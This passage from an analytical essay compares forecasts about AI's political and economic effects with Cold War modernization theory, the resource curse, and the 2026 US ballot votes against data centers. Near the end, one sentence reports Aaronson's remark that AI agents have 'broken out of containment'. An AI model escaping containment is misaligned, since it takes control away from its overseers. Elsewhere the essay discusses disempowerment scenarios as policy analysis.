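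His explanation of public hostility has since changed. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry. If distrust is the cause, teaching people science will not do much to reduce the hostility.

The idea that good outcomes come together returns in the last pages of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei pictures disease defeated, mass poverty ended and democracy revived, with people moved to tears as old ideals come true "all at once". He writes that simple intuitions about fairness lead eventually to democracy, and that humanity "was already headed" there, at least as a statistical tendency. He had given stronger reasons for doubt earlier in the essay. He also presents all this as what could happen if everything goes right, and says it will take a struggle.

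#### *The Adolescence of Technology*

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei attributes good and bad outcomes to the same cause. He repeats that AI could raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, and warns that it could also displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune reports that he has since softened the warning about jobs. He admits that reducing one danger can increase another. Democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, for example, but could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

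He also explains more of the links. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle, and AI surveillance could find opponents before they organized. He therefore thinks such tools tend to favour autocracies structurally, which is a firmer claim than any he made in 2024.

Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population. If AI removes that need, ordinary people lose their leverage. He spends only a few sentences on this because others have written about it.

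In one passage, however, Amodei suggests that AI could lead "inevitably and logically" to the conclusion that democracy is the only viable government for a good future, just as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. The end of feudalism is a poor precedent. Japan abolished its feudal domains in 1871 to modernize, and then built an empire in which elected politicians did not control the army. Amodei's wording is also closer to a moral argument than to a forecast, since a world that had rejected democracy would not count as a good future.

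Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei worries that institutions cannot keep up with technology. Huntington had a similar worry, that weak institutions could not keep up with citizens' demands. A government that let experts make rules quickly while ignoring the public could solve Amodei's problem and make Huntington's worse.

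### When states no longer need workers

Two pessimistic works centre on the link that Amodei leaves to others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

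Losses in one area then spread to the others. A company that has grown rich by replacing its workers can pay for lobbying against the taxes that would support those workers. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become permanent and worldwide, and even lead to human extinction.

Governments depend on their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. AI could replace people in all these roles.

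Kulveit and colleagues allow for some bad outcomes to occur without others. In the milder case, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today, with better public services, but unable to change what their government does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.

Drago, who wrote the reply to Mechanize, and Rudolf Laine link powerlessness to poverty more tightly. Their argument in The Intelligence Curse (2025) has four steps:

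1. Governments and companies invest in people who bring them money or could threaten their power.
2. AI will do people's work better and more cheaply, so the money will come from AI.
3. Governments that live on oil or minerals tend to neglect their people. Economists call this the resource curse.
4. Governments that live on AI will therefore neglect theirs too, and more completely, because oil runs out and still needs some workers.

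In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes an even worse combination, in which AI companies absorb much of the world economy, elites stop paying for public education, and people give up learning skills that machines already have. Output could then shrink instead of booming. But Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

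### The evidence from oil states

The third step of the intelligence curse argument can be tested on existing countries. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example of such an exception.

Other researchers doubt that there is a general rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades, instead of comparing them at one time, and found no overall tendency for oil to bring dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil from foreign companies and kept more of the money. If they are right, the effect of oil depends on who receives the income. That would support Drago and Laine's reasoning about incentives but make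 the curse less automatic.

The evidence that resources make countries poorer is weaker still. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* describes a 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad that made the blogger doubt the curse. Alexeev and Conrad found that resource wealth is associated with higher growth on average and has no consistent effect on the quality of institutions. Income figures for 2011 and 2020 show no evidence of a curse either.

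Results can vary widely between dictatorships. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

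Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote at length, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south and spent money to prevent another. Omanis became healthier, but the sultan did not give up power, so they did not become freer.

Some pessimists overlook such cases. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is false of both. The paper makes the opposite mistake to the one Packenham described. It infers from one bad outcome, a government that does not need its citizens' taxes, that the other bad outcomes must be present too.

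Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays people off can stop at any time, and that AI surveillance and drones will make revolt hopeless. The second reply is more important because it makes their forecast depend on how well automated police can control a crowd, as well as on who earns the money.

### Does needed labour bring power?

Both pessimistic works assume that people have power partly because others need their work. History only partly supports this. Foreigners make up about 95% of Qatar's workforce, but they cannot vote and can be deported. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy hardly needs, get free schooling and health care, though they have little say in government either. In 1860 cotton made up more than half of American exports, but the enslaved people who grew it had no political rights.

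People gain power from their labour when they can withhold it, as Iran's oil workers and then its army did in the revolution. The Shah's government depended on oil revenue, but it still needed Iranians to pump the oil and serve as soldiers. Machines that could do both jobs would have removed the two means by which Iranians brought him down. This is the best historical support for the pessimists' fear.

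Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people gained power in the first place is more doubtful. They say the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. This is modernization theory with an added prediction that the process will run backwards. They also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the view that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. But Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach children obedience.

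Even if industry's need for workers helped create democracy, democracy could survive without that need, because the conditions that sustain it can differ from those that created it. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in rich countries rarely dare to cut their pensions, because retirees vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because soldiers and officials respect elections, which again makes the security forces crucial.

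### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticized *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out social conflict. He argues that in both, every feedback loop makes matters worse while the public just watches. He expects some people to organize against AI and others, whose jobs depend on it, to defend it. He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way through the United States, China and Europe, which have very different institutions.

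His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect an AI breakthrough. The break could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it. In that case, a forecast of disempowerment would be wrong partly because people believed it, as sometimes happens with warnings.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and they answer that companies would use their new wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they never estimate how much resistance it would take to overcome that influence.

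Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The Luddites lost, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better. Threshing machines did not return on the old scale, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots became more likely to elect supporters of voting reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the vote the next year.

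In each of these cases, though, employers and the state still needed the protesters, or people like them. The same is true of the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI through a strike in 2023. Protest will therefore probably work best before AI can replace the protesters. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that his list of social mechanisms is not yet a model that could give probabilities.

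### Where the arguments are thinnest

None of these works simply lists outcomes without giving any reasons, but they differ in how many of their links they argue for.

| Work | What comes together | How far the links are argued | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Health, growth and eventually democracy | Reasons given, on the condition that democracies lead in AI. The closing pages assume more. | From better lives to democracy within ten years |
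| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Fast growth, job losses and stronger autocrats | A mechanism for most dangers | From lost jobs to lost political influence |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Human loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state | Many links, nearly all reinforcing one another | From local losses to a permanent, worldwide one |
| The Intelligence Curse | Powerlessness and poverty | Detailed on incentives, with counterexamples | From AI revenue to neglect in established democracies |
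| Carvalho | Concentrated wealth, broken institutions and falling output | Three mechanisms, presented as a tail risk | From competition with AI to a collapse in human skills |
| *Position* | Oil or AI revenue, unresponsive government and poverty | The resource curse taken as settled | From oil revenue to poverty |

Drago and Laine come closest to offering a test. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They write that the curse will be taking hold when governments' accounts look more like those of Norway (about 30% of revenue from oil), Saudi Arabia (75% from oil) or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining). But Norway and Congo get similar shares and treat their people very differently, so the share alone predicts little about how a government will treat its people.

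Ireland is a closer comparison. Corporate tax rose from about 11% of its tax revenue in 2014 to about 27% in 2023, and ten companies paid roughly half of that corporate tax. Ireland remained a democracy and spent more on schools and hospitals. But its employers still needed workers, so the main cause Drago and Laine describe was missing. A better test would follow a country like Ireland after AI had replaced much of its workforce. If Drago and Laine are right, spending per pupil there should fall even while tax revenue rises.

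## Forecasters with a stake, and politics left out of the forecast

Most of the companies that pay half of Ireland's corporate tax are American, so a change in American tax law could shrink Irish school budgets even if nothing changed in Ireland. Modernization theorists mostly omitted such outside influences from their forecasts. They should have noticed at least the influence of the United States government, because many of the theorists advised it or took its money.

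### Countries as separate units

Cutright's comparison plots each country as one point on a graph, which makes its politics appear to follow from its own newspapers and telephones. A comparison like this leaves out foreign intervention. In August 1953, the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had nationalized a British oil company. The result would be counted as Iran's own lack of political development. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, about two in five of which succeeded.

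Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist who worked in Brazil and Chile, objected mainly that modernization theory left out trade and capital. He distinguished undeveloped countries from underdeveloped ones. England in 1500 was undeveloped, meaning that it was poor but no richer power was draining it. Bolivia was underdeveloped, because its silver had enriched Spain and left the mining region poor. In *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America* (1967), Frank described a chain in which a peasant sells to a local merchant, the merchant to an exporter in the capital, and the exporter to a firm abroad. Each buyer keeps part of the surplus. On this view, Latin America was not starting from Rostow's "traditional society", because trade with Europe had remade the region centuries earlier.

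Frank thought poor countries developed most when their ties to rich countries were weakest, and pointed to the growth of Latin American industry during the Depression and the two world wars. The evidence is mixed. The historian Warren Dean found that profits from coffee exports had financed the growth of São Paulo's factories, and that the First World War held them back by cutting off imported machinery.

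The Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso and his Chilean colleague Enzo Faletto gave domestic politics a larger role. In *Dependencia y desarrollo en América Latina* (1969), they argued that the effect of foreign capital depends on who controls a country's exports. Argentine landowners owned the cattle and wheat and built a state around those exports, while foreign companies owned Chile's big copper mines. Cardoso and Faletto also thought a dependent country could industrialize through an alliance of foreign firms, local owners and the state, with most workers left out.

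According to Cullather's essay on the website American Foreign Relations, these two books dominated American university teaching on underdevelopment in the 1970s and 1980s. Dependency theorists also made forecasts that failed, but they were right that a forecaster can't treat Chile as a closed system when foreigners own its main industry.

### From MIT to the White House

Max Millikan spent 1951–52 as an assistant director of the CIA, and the agency paid for some of the early research at his MIT center. One product was Rostow's *The Dynamics of Soviet Society* (1953), which had a secret version for officials and a public one. *Modernization Theory, Internal War, and the Legitimization of U.S. Capitalism* (Paron, 2026) describes Millikan and above all Rostow as the center's link to policymakers.

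In January 1961 Rostow became Kennedy's deputy national security adviser. That year he told soldiers on a counter-guerrilla course at Fort Bragg that communists were "scavengers of the modernization process", who exploit the weakness of a country on its way to take-off. If so, a government only needed to hold off the guerrillas until growth removed their opportunity.

In Latin America, officials tried to speed up that growth through the Alliance for Progress. Its charter foresaw at least $20 billion of outside money over ten years. Economic growth came close to its target, but most of the social goals were further off:

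| Goal for the 1960s | Result by about 1970 |
|---|---|
| Raise life expectancy by at least five years | Up by about four years |
| Halve deaths among children under five | Down by about a quarter |
| End adult illiteracy | About one adult in four still could not read |
| Replace unjust systems of landholding | Few landless families received land |

Land reform required parliaments full of landowners to vote to break up estates like their own, and the charter included no plan for winning their votes. The United States also made the political goals harder to reach by training Latin American armies to fight guerrillas and, in 1964, by sending ships toward Brazil in case the generals' coup met resistance.

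In South Vietnam the same ideas led to the strategic hamlet program. From early 1962 the government of Ngo Dinh Diem, with American money and advice, moved peasants into settlements behind ditches and bamboo fences. The fences were meant to keep guerrillas out, and the schools, clinics and village elections were meant to tie the peasants to the state. By mid-1963 the government claimed more than 7,000 hamlets with over 8 million residents.

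Many of the strategic hamlets existed mainly on paper. Peasants resented leaving their fields and family graves, and often had to build the fences without pay. After soldiers overthrew Diem in November 1963, an American official in Long An province reported that guerrillas and residents had destroyed three-quarters of its 200 hamlets since the summer. The planners had treated the guerrillas as a symptom of a difficult transition and given much less thought to why villagers might prefer them to the government. The communists had fought the French and handed out land, some of which Diem's officials then gave back to the landlords.

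### Did the sponsors cause the errors?

Historians disagree about where the theory's blind spots came from. Michael Latham, in *Modernization as Ideology* (2000), argues that the theory restated an older American belief in a mission to improve other peoples. Officials who held this belief could explain each failure as poor execution. Cullather's list of successive names for pacification in Vietnam supports him. The names included "rural construction", "revolutionary development" and "Operation Takeoff".

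Nils Gilman's *Mandarins of the Future* (2003) puts more weight on the theorists' own convictions. They were liberals who thought that experts and a welfare state had largely solved America's social problems, and they wanted the same for everyone else. In Gilman's account, they told Washington what they already believed.

Gilman's explanation fits the errors better than bribery does. Marx developed a theory of stages without American government funding. Huntington advised the State Department on Vietnam and was still modernization theory's best-known critic, so government work did not prevent doubt.

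Paron reads the papers that Parsons, Lipset and Pye gave at a 1961 Princeton symposium on "internal war" as a defence of American capitalism. The papers did attribute revolts to incomplete modernization, which implied that the remedy was to become more like American society. But a close reading can only show what officials could use a theory to justify, not that their funding produced it. Parsons's faith in the American order also led him to forecast that communist states would move toward democracy, which came true in much of Eastern Europe.

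Sponsors probably had more influence on what researchers left out. In 1964 the US Army planned Project Camelot, a study costing up to $6 million that would model the causes of revolt in poor countries and how governments could prevent it. An army paying for such a model is unlikely to want its own interventions listed among the causes. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Chile, refused to take part and warned Chilean colleagues about the sponsor. The Pentagon cancelled the project in July 1965 after protests in Chile.

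Sponsors also prolonged the errors. In Cullather's account, social scientists had demolished the theory's premises by the early 1970s, but policymakers went on using its prescriptions. Henry Kissinger conceded that economic development had no "automatic stabilizing factor", but only after experience had shown this. Rostow, who was President Johnson's national security adviser from 1966 to 1969, never gave up the theory. In the 1990s he was still arguing that the war had given Vietnam's neighbours time to grow.

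### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasters with influence have another problem, because their forecasts may change how people act. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularized the idea in 1948, described a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money. His example of a self-defeating forecast, which fails because people believe it, was Marx's prediction that workers would become ever poorer. That prediction encouraged workers to form unions, which fought for higher wages.

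A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose the chance of mass layoffs in an industry is 60% if nobody expects them, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast leads to enough preparation to lower the chance by half a point. A forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%, so it would be wrong. A forecast of 40% would lower the chance by 20 points, to 40%, so it would be correct.

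When a forecast can be self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can be correct. If two governments will race to build a weapon only when each expects the other to, a forecast of whether they will race can come true either way, depending on which outcome they expect. An adviser who persuades both governments to expect a race will be right partly because the advice helped cause it.

### Companies that forecast what they sell

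The heads of AI companies forecast the effects of their own products and, as Barkett noted, describe futures in which firms like theirs are needed. They also try to influence who writes the rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced $50.7 million that two networks of super PACs put into the 2026 primaries. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded one network, Leading the Future. Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which favours tighter regulation. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law.

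These interests don't all lead to the same forecast. A company may predict great benefits to attract customers, or great dangers to bring about rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of the latter. Since a critic can find a motive behind almost any forecast, the motive alone is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong.

Looking at which outcomes a forecaster leaves out is more useful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for competition with China. In one, American policymakers tighten controls on AI chips, stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies, which then lead by a wide margin. In the other, policymakers do not act, and Chinese companies catch up or even pull ahead.

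The two scenarios leave out the possibility that Congress adopts all the policies and China catches up anyway, and the possibility that Congress does nothing and China stays behind. Anthropic has evidence that chips matter, including an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. But two scenarios that differ in whether politicians follow the company's advice can't show how likely that advice is to work.

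### The "entente" of democracies

Amodei first proposed his coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The coalition would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority ("the stick") and share the benefits with countries that support its strategy to promote democracy ("the carrot"). Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991".

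Cold War aid in return for alignment had a mixed record. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, which started up in 1967 and passed to the Islamic Republic in 1979. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. Recipients could also change partners. In July 1956, Washington withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam. A week later Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union eventually financed the dam.

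Unlike a reactor supplier, an AI company can cut off a foreign customer overnight if the model runs on the company's own servers, which favours Amodei's plan. But governments know this, and some will pay for a weaker model that nobody can switch off. They also have to guess what Washington will do next. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips, and put Poland, a NATO member, in the middle group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Anyone forecasting Poland's use of AI from Polish data alone would have missed both decisions.

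*Current Affairs* objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He has partly answered this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying group, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, further down.

#### Could the forecast start the race?

Tegmark mainly objects that the plan would create the danger it is meant to prevent. If the West pursues it, he writes, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects people to lose control of the AI whichever side finishes first.

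A mistaken forecast has helped start an arms race before. In the late 1950s American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook it in land-based missiles. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

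Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. He wants to deny China chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that Beijing's large chip programs began years before the American export controls. That timing is evidence against the idea that American policy created China's ambitions, though it can't show how hard China would compete if it felt less threatened.

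Anthropic and Tegmark agree more than their language suggests, since both fear a close race, in which companies would release models with less testing. Anthropic wants to prevent such a race by securing a large American lead, whereas Tegmark wants each country, out of self-interest, to ban AI it can't control and to coordinate with others afterwards. Chinese spending before and after each tightening of the controls would be useful evidence, if anyone outside China could measure it well.

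### What insiders know

People inside AI companies can reply that they know the technology best, because they use models months before the public does and see which methods are working. Having a stake in a claim also doesn't make it false. Tegmark distrusts the companies' motives, but he notes that academics with no shares to sell also warn of losing control, as do former employees who risked their stock options by speaking out. Commercial motives alone can't explain why people with such different interests agree.

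Most of this inside knowledge is about AI capabilities. An engineer at Anthropic knows far more about what the next model will do than a county commissioner in Ohio does, but probably less about whether the county will let anyone build a data center to run it.

### The data-center votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the side against data centers won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the site.

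Citizens organized much of the opposition to data centers. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes Conserve Ohio, a movement with supporters from both parties that won restrictions in all ten cities and villages where it backed them.

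The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates the opposition, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. An exit poll that Stanciuc cites is better evidence of national opinion. In that poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

#### Who saw it coming?

The more ambitious forecasts mostly left out local politics. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a trillion-dollar computing cluster by about 2030 and treated permits and climate rules as obstacles for the government to remove. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* called for far more infrastructure without discussing who would live near it. In May 2026 Anthropic listed domestic political stability as one of four fronts in the competition with China, but wrote that it would not focus on that front.

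In January 2026 Amodei wrote that a backlash was "brewing", and mentioned data-center bans. But he thought much of it was about things that "aren't actually problems", such as water use. He may be right about the water, but a forecast of what voters will do has to start from what they object to, whether or not the objection is sound.

Journalists who followed local and state politics came closest. Fortune (2025) reported a year before the vote that some observers expected data centers to become a populist wedge issue in 2026. In April, Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* suggested that opposition to them might influence much more than local elections. These forecasts were right about the direction, but they gave no numbers, and words like "could" and "may" made them hard to get wrong. An early version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed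 "at least five" measures, but it counted only those already scheduled and would have been a poor forecast of the eventual 41.

The industry's political spending did little to help. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Many Republicans lost that night for other reasons, so these losses are weak evidence of what the money could do in a calmer year. Still, the result counts somewhat against Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that AI companies will turn their wealth into political influence.

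The companies' forecasts may have helped their opponents. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, predictions of rapid automation were partly self-defeating. But Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers, and those bills would probably have risen regardless of what Amodei wrote about jobs.

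The votes could matter beyond the towns that held them. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Texas has elected Gina Hinojosa as governor, and she campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction in Texas, is meant mostly for Anthropic, whose favourable scenario for 2028 depends on America's lead in computing power.

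Companies may respond by building abroad, for example in the Persian Gulf, where no town council can stop them. Amodei has warned that an undemocratic government could seize the data centers on its territory and use the AI running in them. A zoning vote in Ohio could make such a seizure more likely, and a forecaster who studied Ohio and the Gulf separately would miss the connection.

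## How far the comparison with AI holds

One election night is a short time to judge a forecast about data centers, and thirty years may have been too short to judge modernization theory. Many of its critics judged it between 1965 and 1980, when democracy was in retreat. A defender can argue that the changes it predicted simply took longer than expected. People who make bold forecasts about AI can add that the theory's opponents forecast no better, and that AI has little in common with a steelworks or a radio.

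### Early or wrong?

Several of the dictatorships that seemed to contradict the theory in the early 1970s later became democracies. In April 1974 Portuguese officers, tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, overthrew a dictatorship almost fifty years old. In Spain, Franco's parliament voted in 1976 for the reform that abolished it. South Korea held a direct presidential election in 1987, but two opposition leaders split the vote and General Chun's chosen successor won. The opposition first won the presidency in 1997. Taiwan's government lifted martial law in 1987 after 38 years, and the ruling party lost the presidency in 2000. Huntington counted at least 30 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 1990.

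All four countries had first become more urban, industrial and educated, as the theory required. But the theory did not identify a colonial war or a dictator's death as the trigger.

Lucian Pye, the former chairman of the SSRC committee, wrote in *Political Modernization* (1979) that scholars had lost interest in political development partly because events in the Third World had challenged their concepts. He later announced the theory's "vindication" in the subtitle of *Political Science and the Crisis of Authoritarianism* (1990), where he argued that a crisis of legitimacy was undermining authoritarian governments of every kind, including communist ones. His forecast was more careful than the subtitle suggests, because he expected many "part-free, part-authoritarian systems" and thought that political decisions would settle the outcome in each country.

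Fukuyama made a bolder argument in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), that two forces give history a direction. The first is modern science, which makes states richer and stronger and so pushes them all toward industrial capitalism. The second is people's desire to be recognized as equals, an idea he took from the philosopher Hegel. He thought only liberal democracy could satisfy that desire, and he admitted that the first force alone might produce prosperous dictatorships. His theory is openly teleological, since he thought no better form of government remained to be found.

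Events since then fit Pye's forecast better than Fukuyama's. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' ratings of countries' politics, collected by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025. Pye had described something close to what are now called "electoral autocracies", where rulers hold elections but do not compete fairly. About 3.8 billion people live in them, according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

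The decline in democracy is larger when countries are weighted by population. With every country counted equally, democracy in 2025 was back at its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, it was back at its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. India explains much of the difference. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people make up most of that fall. By V-Dem's ratings, India stayed democratic while it was very poor and stopped being a democracy after 25 years of rapid growth. Turkey, which Lerner saw moving "Toward the Future", is also listed among the countries that stopped being democracies.

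These ratings depend partly on experts' judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, showed little worldwide decline, and that the experts may have become more pessimistic. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks today's decline is slower and less violent than those of the 20th century. Portugal, Spain, South Korea and Taiwan are all still democracies. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours. These cases fit the finding that democracies rarely collapse in rich countries.

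The verdict on the theory has therefore changed with the date. In 1975 it looked wrong, in 1990 right, and in 2025 doubtful again.

#### What a late success is worth

A forecast without a date will often come true by luck. If a dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year, the rate Przeworski and Limongi tried out on Taiwan, it has a 64% chance of doing so within 50 years. A 1960 forecast that South Korea would "one day" be a democracy would have had those odds of coming true by 2010, even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

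How much the delay matters depends on who is using the forecast. A Korean who was 20 when General Park took power in 1961 was 46 at the election of 1987. For that person, the forecast was right about the direction but wrong throughout early adulthood. An American official deciding whether to support Park for four more years could not have used it either. But it might have helped someone designing schools to last fifty years.

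Forecasts about AI have the same problem. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that employment in radiology has grown since then, partly because making scans faster and cheaper increased demand for them. Hinton may still be right about the direction. A medical student who took his advice in 2016 gave up a career in a growing field, but one who starts training in 2027 and hopes to work until 2065 has more reason to consider his forecast.

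### The opponents failed too

Dependency theorists explained Latin America's troubles better than Rostow did, but they did not expect East Asia's industrial rise. Frank argued that poor countries develop most when their ties to rich ones are weakest. South Korea and Taiwan were Japanese colonies until 1945, then depended on American aid and troops and sold much of what they made to American customers. By Frank's reasoning they should have stayed poor, but South Korea's exports grew from about 3% of national income in 1960 to around 30% in 1980, and factory wages rose quickly.

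A dependency theorist could reply that neither country simply opened its markets. Both governments directed bank lending, protected new industries and limited what foreigners could own, much as critics of free trade had advised. The United States also supported them for military reasons and tolerated their barriers to American goods. This reply has some merit, and Cardoso and Faletto had accepted that a dependent country could industrialize, but it doesn't justify Frank's advice to cut ties. Cuba broke with the United States after its 1959 revolution and came to rely on Soviet subsidies. When those ended, its economy shrank by about a third.

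Frank later changed his mind about Asia. In *ReOrient* (1998) he argued that it had been the centre of the world economy until about 1800 and was regaining that position. Someone who decided in 1970 that Frank must be right because Rostow was wrong would not have foreseen Asia's rise, one of the largest economic changes of the next thirty years.

#### Sceptics whom AI has overtaken

Doubters of AI have made the same kind of mistake. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) recounts his next forecast, in 1996, that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued for about twenty years that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013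 the person no longer added anything.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls sceptical computer scientists saying twenty years ago that they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and when AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has since done both. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Aaronson complains that many sceptics respond to each achievement by naming a harder one. Believers in modernization did the same thing when they called every dictatorship a delay.

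Even careful sceptics have had to revise their views. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of scientific insight, when someone finds a surprising connection between distant fields. Four months later his assessment looked like a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics.

All of these were capability forecasts, and their failure does not show that forecasts of rapid social change are right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made both kinds of forecast in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong, and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. They are his opponents, and one essay is a small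 sample. But the same person made both sets of predictions at the same time with the same information, so a lack of talent can't explain the difference.

### The case for slow change

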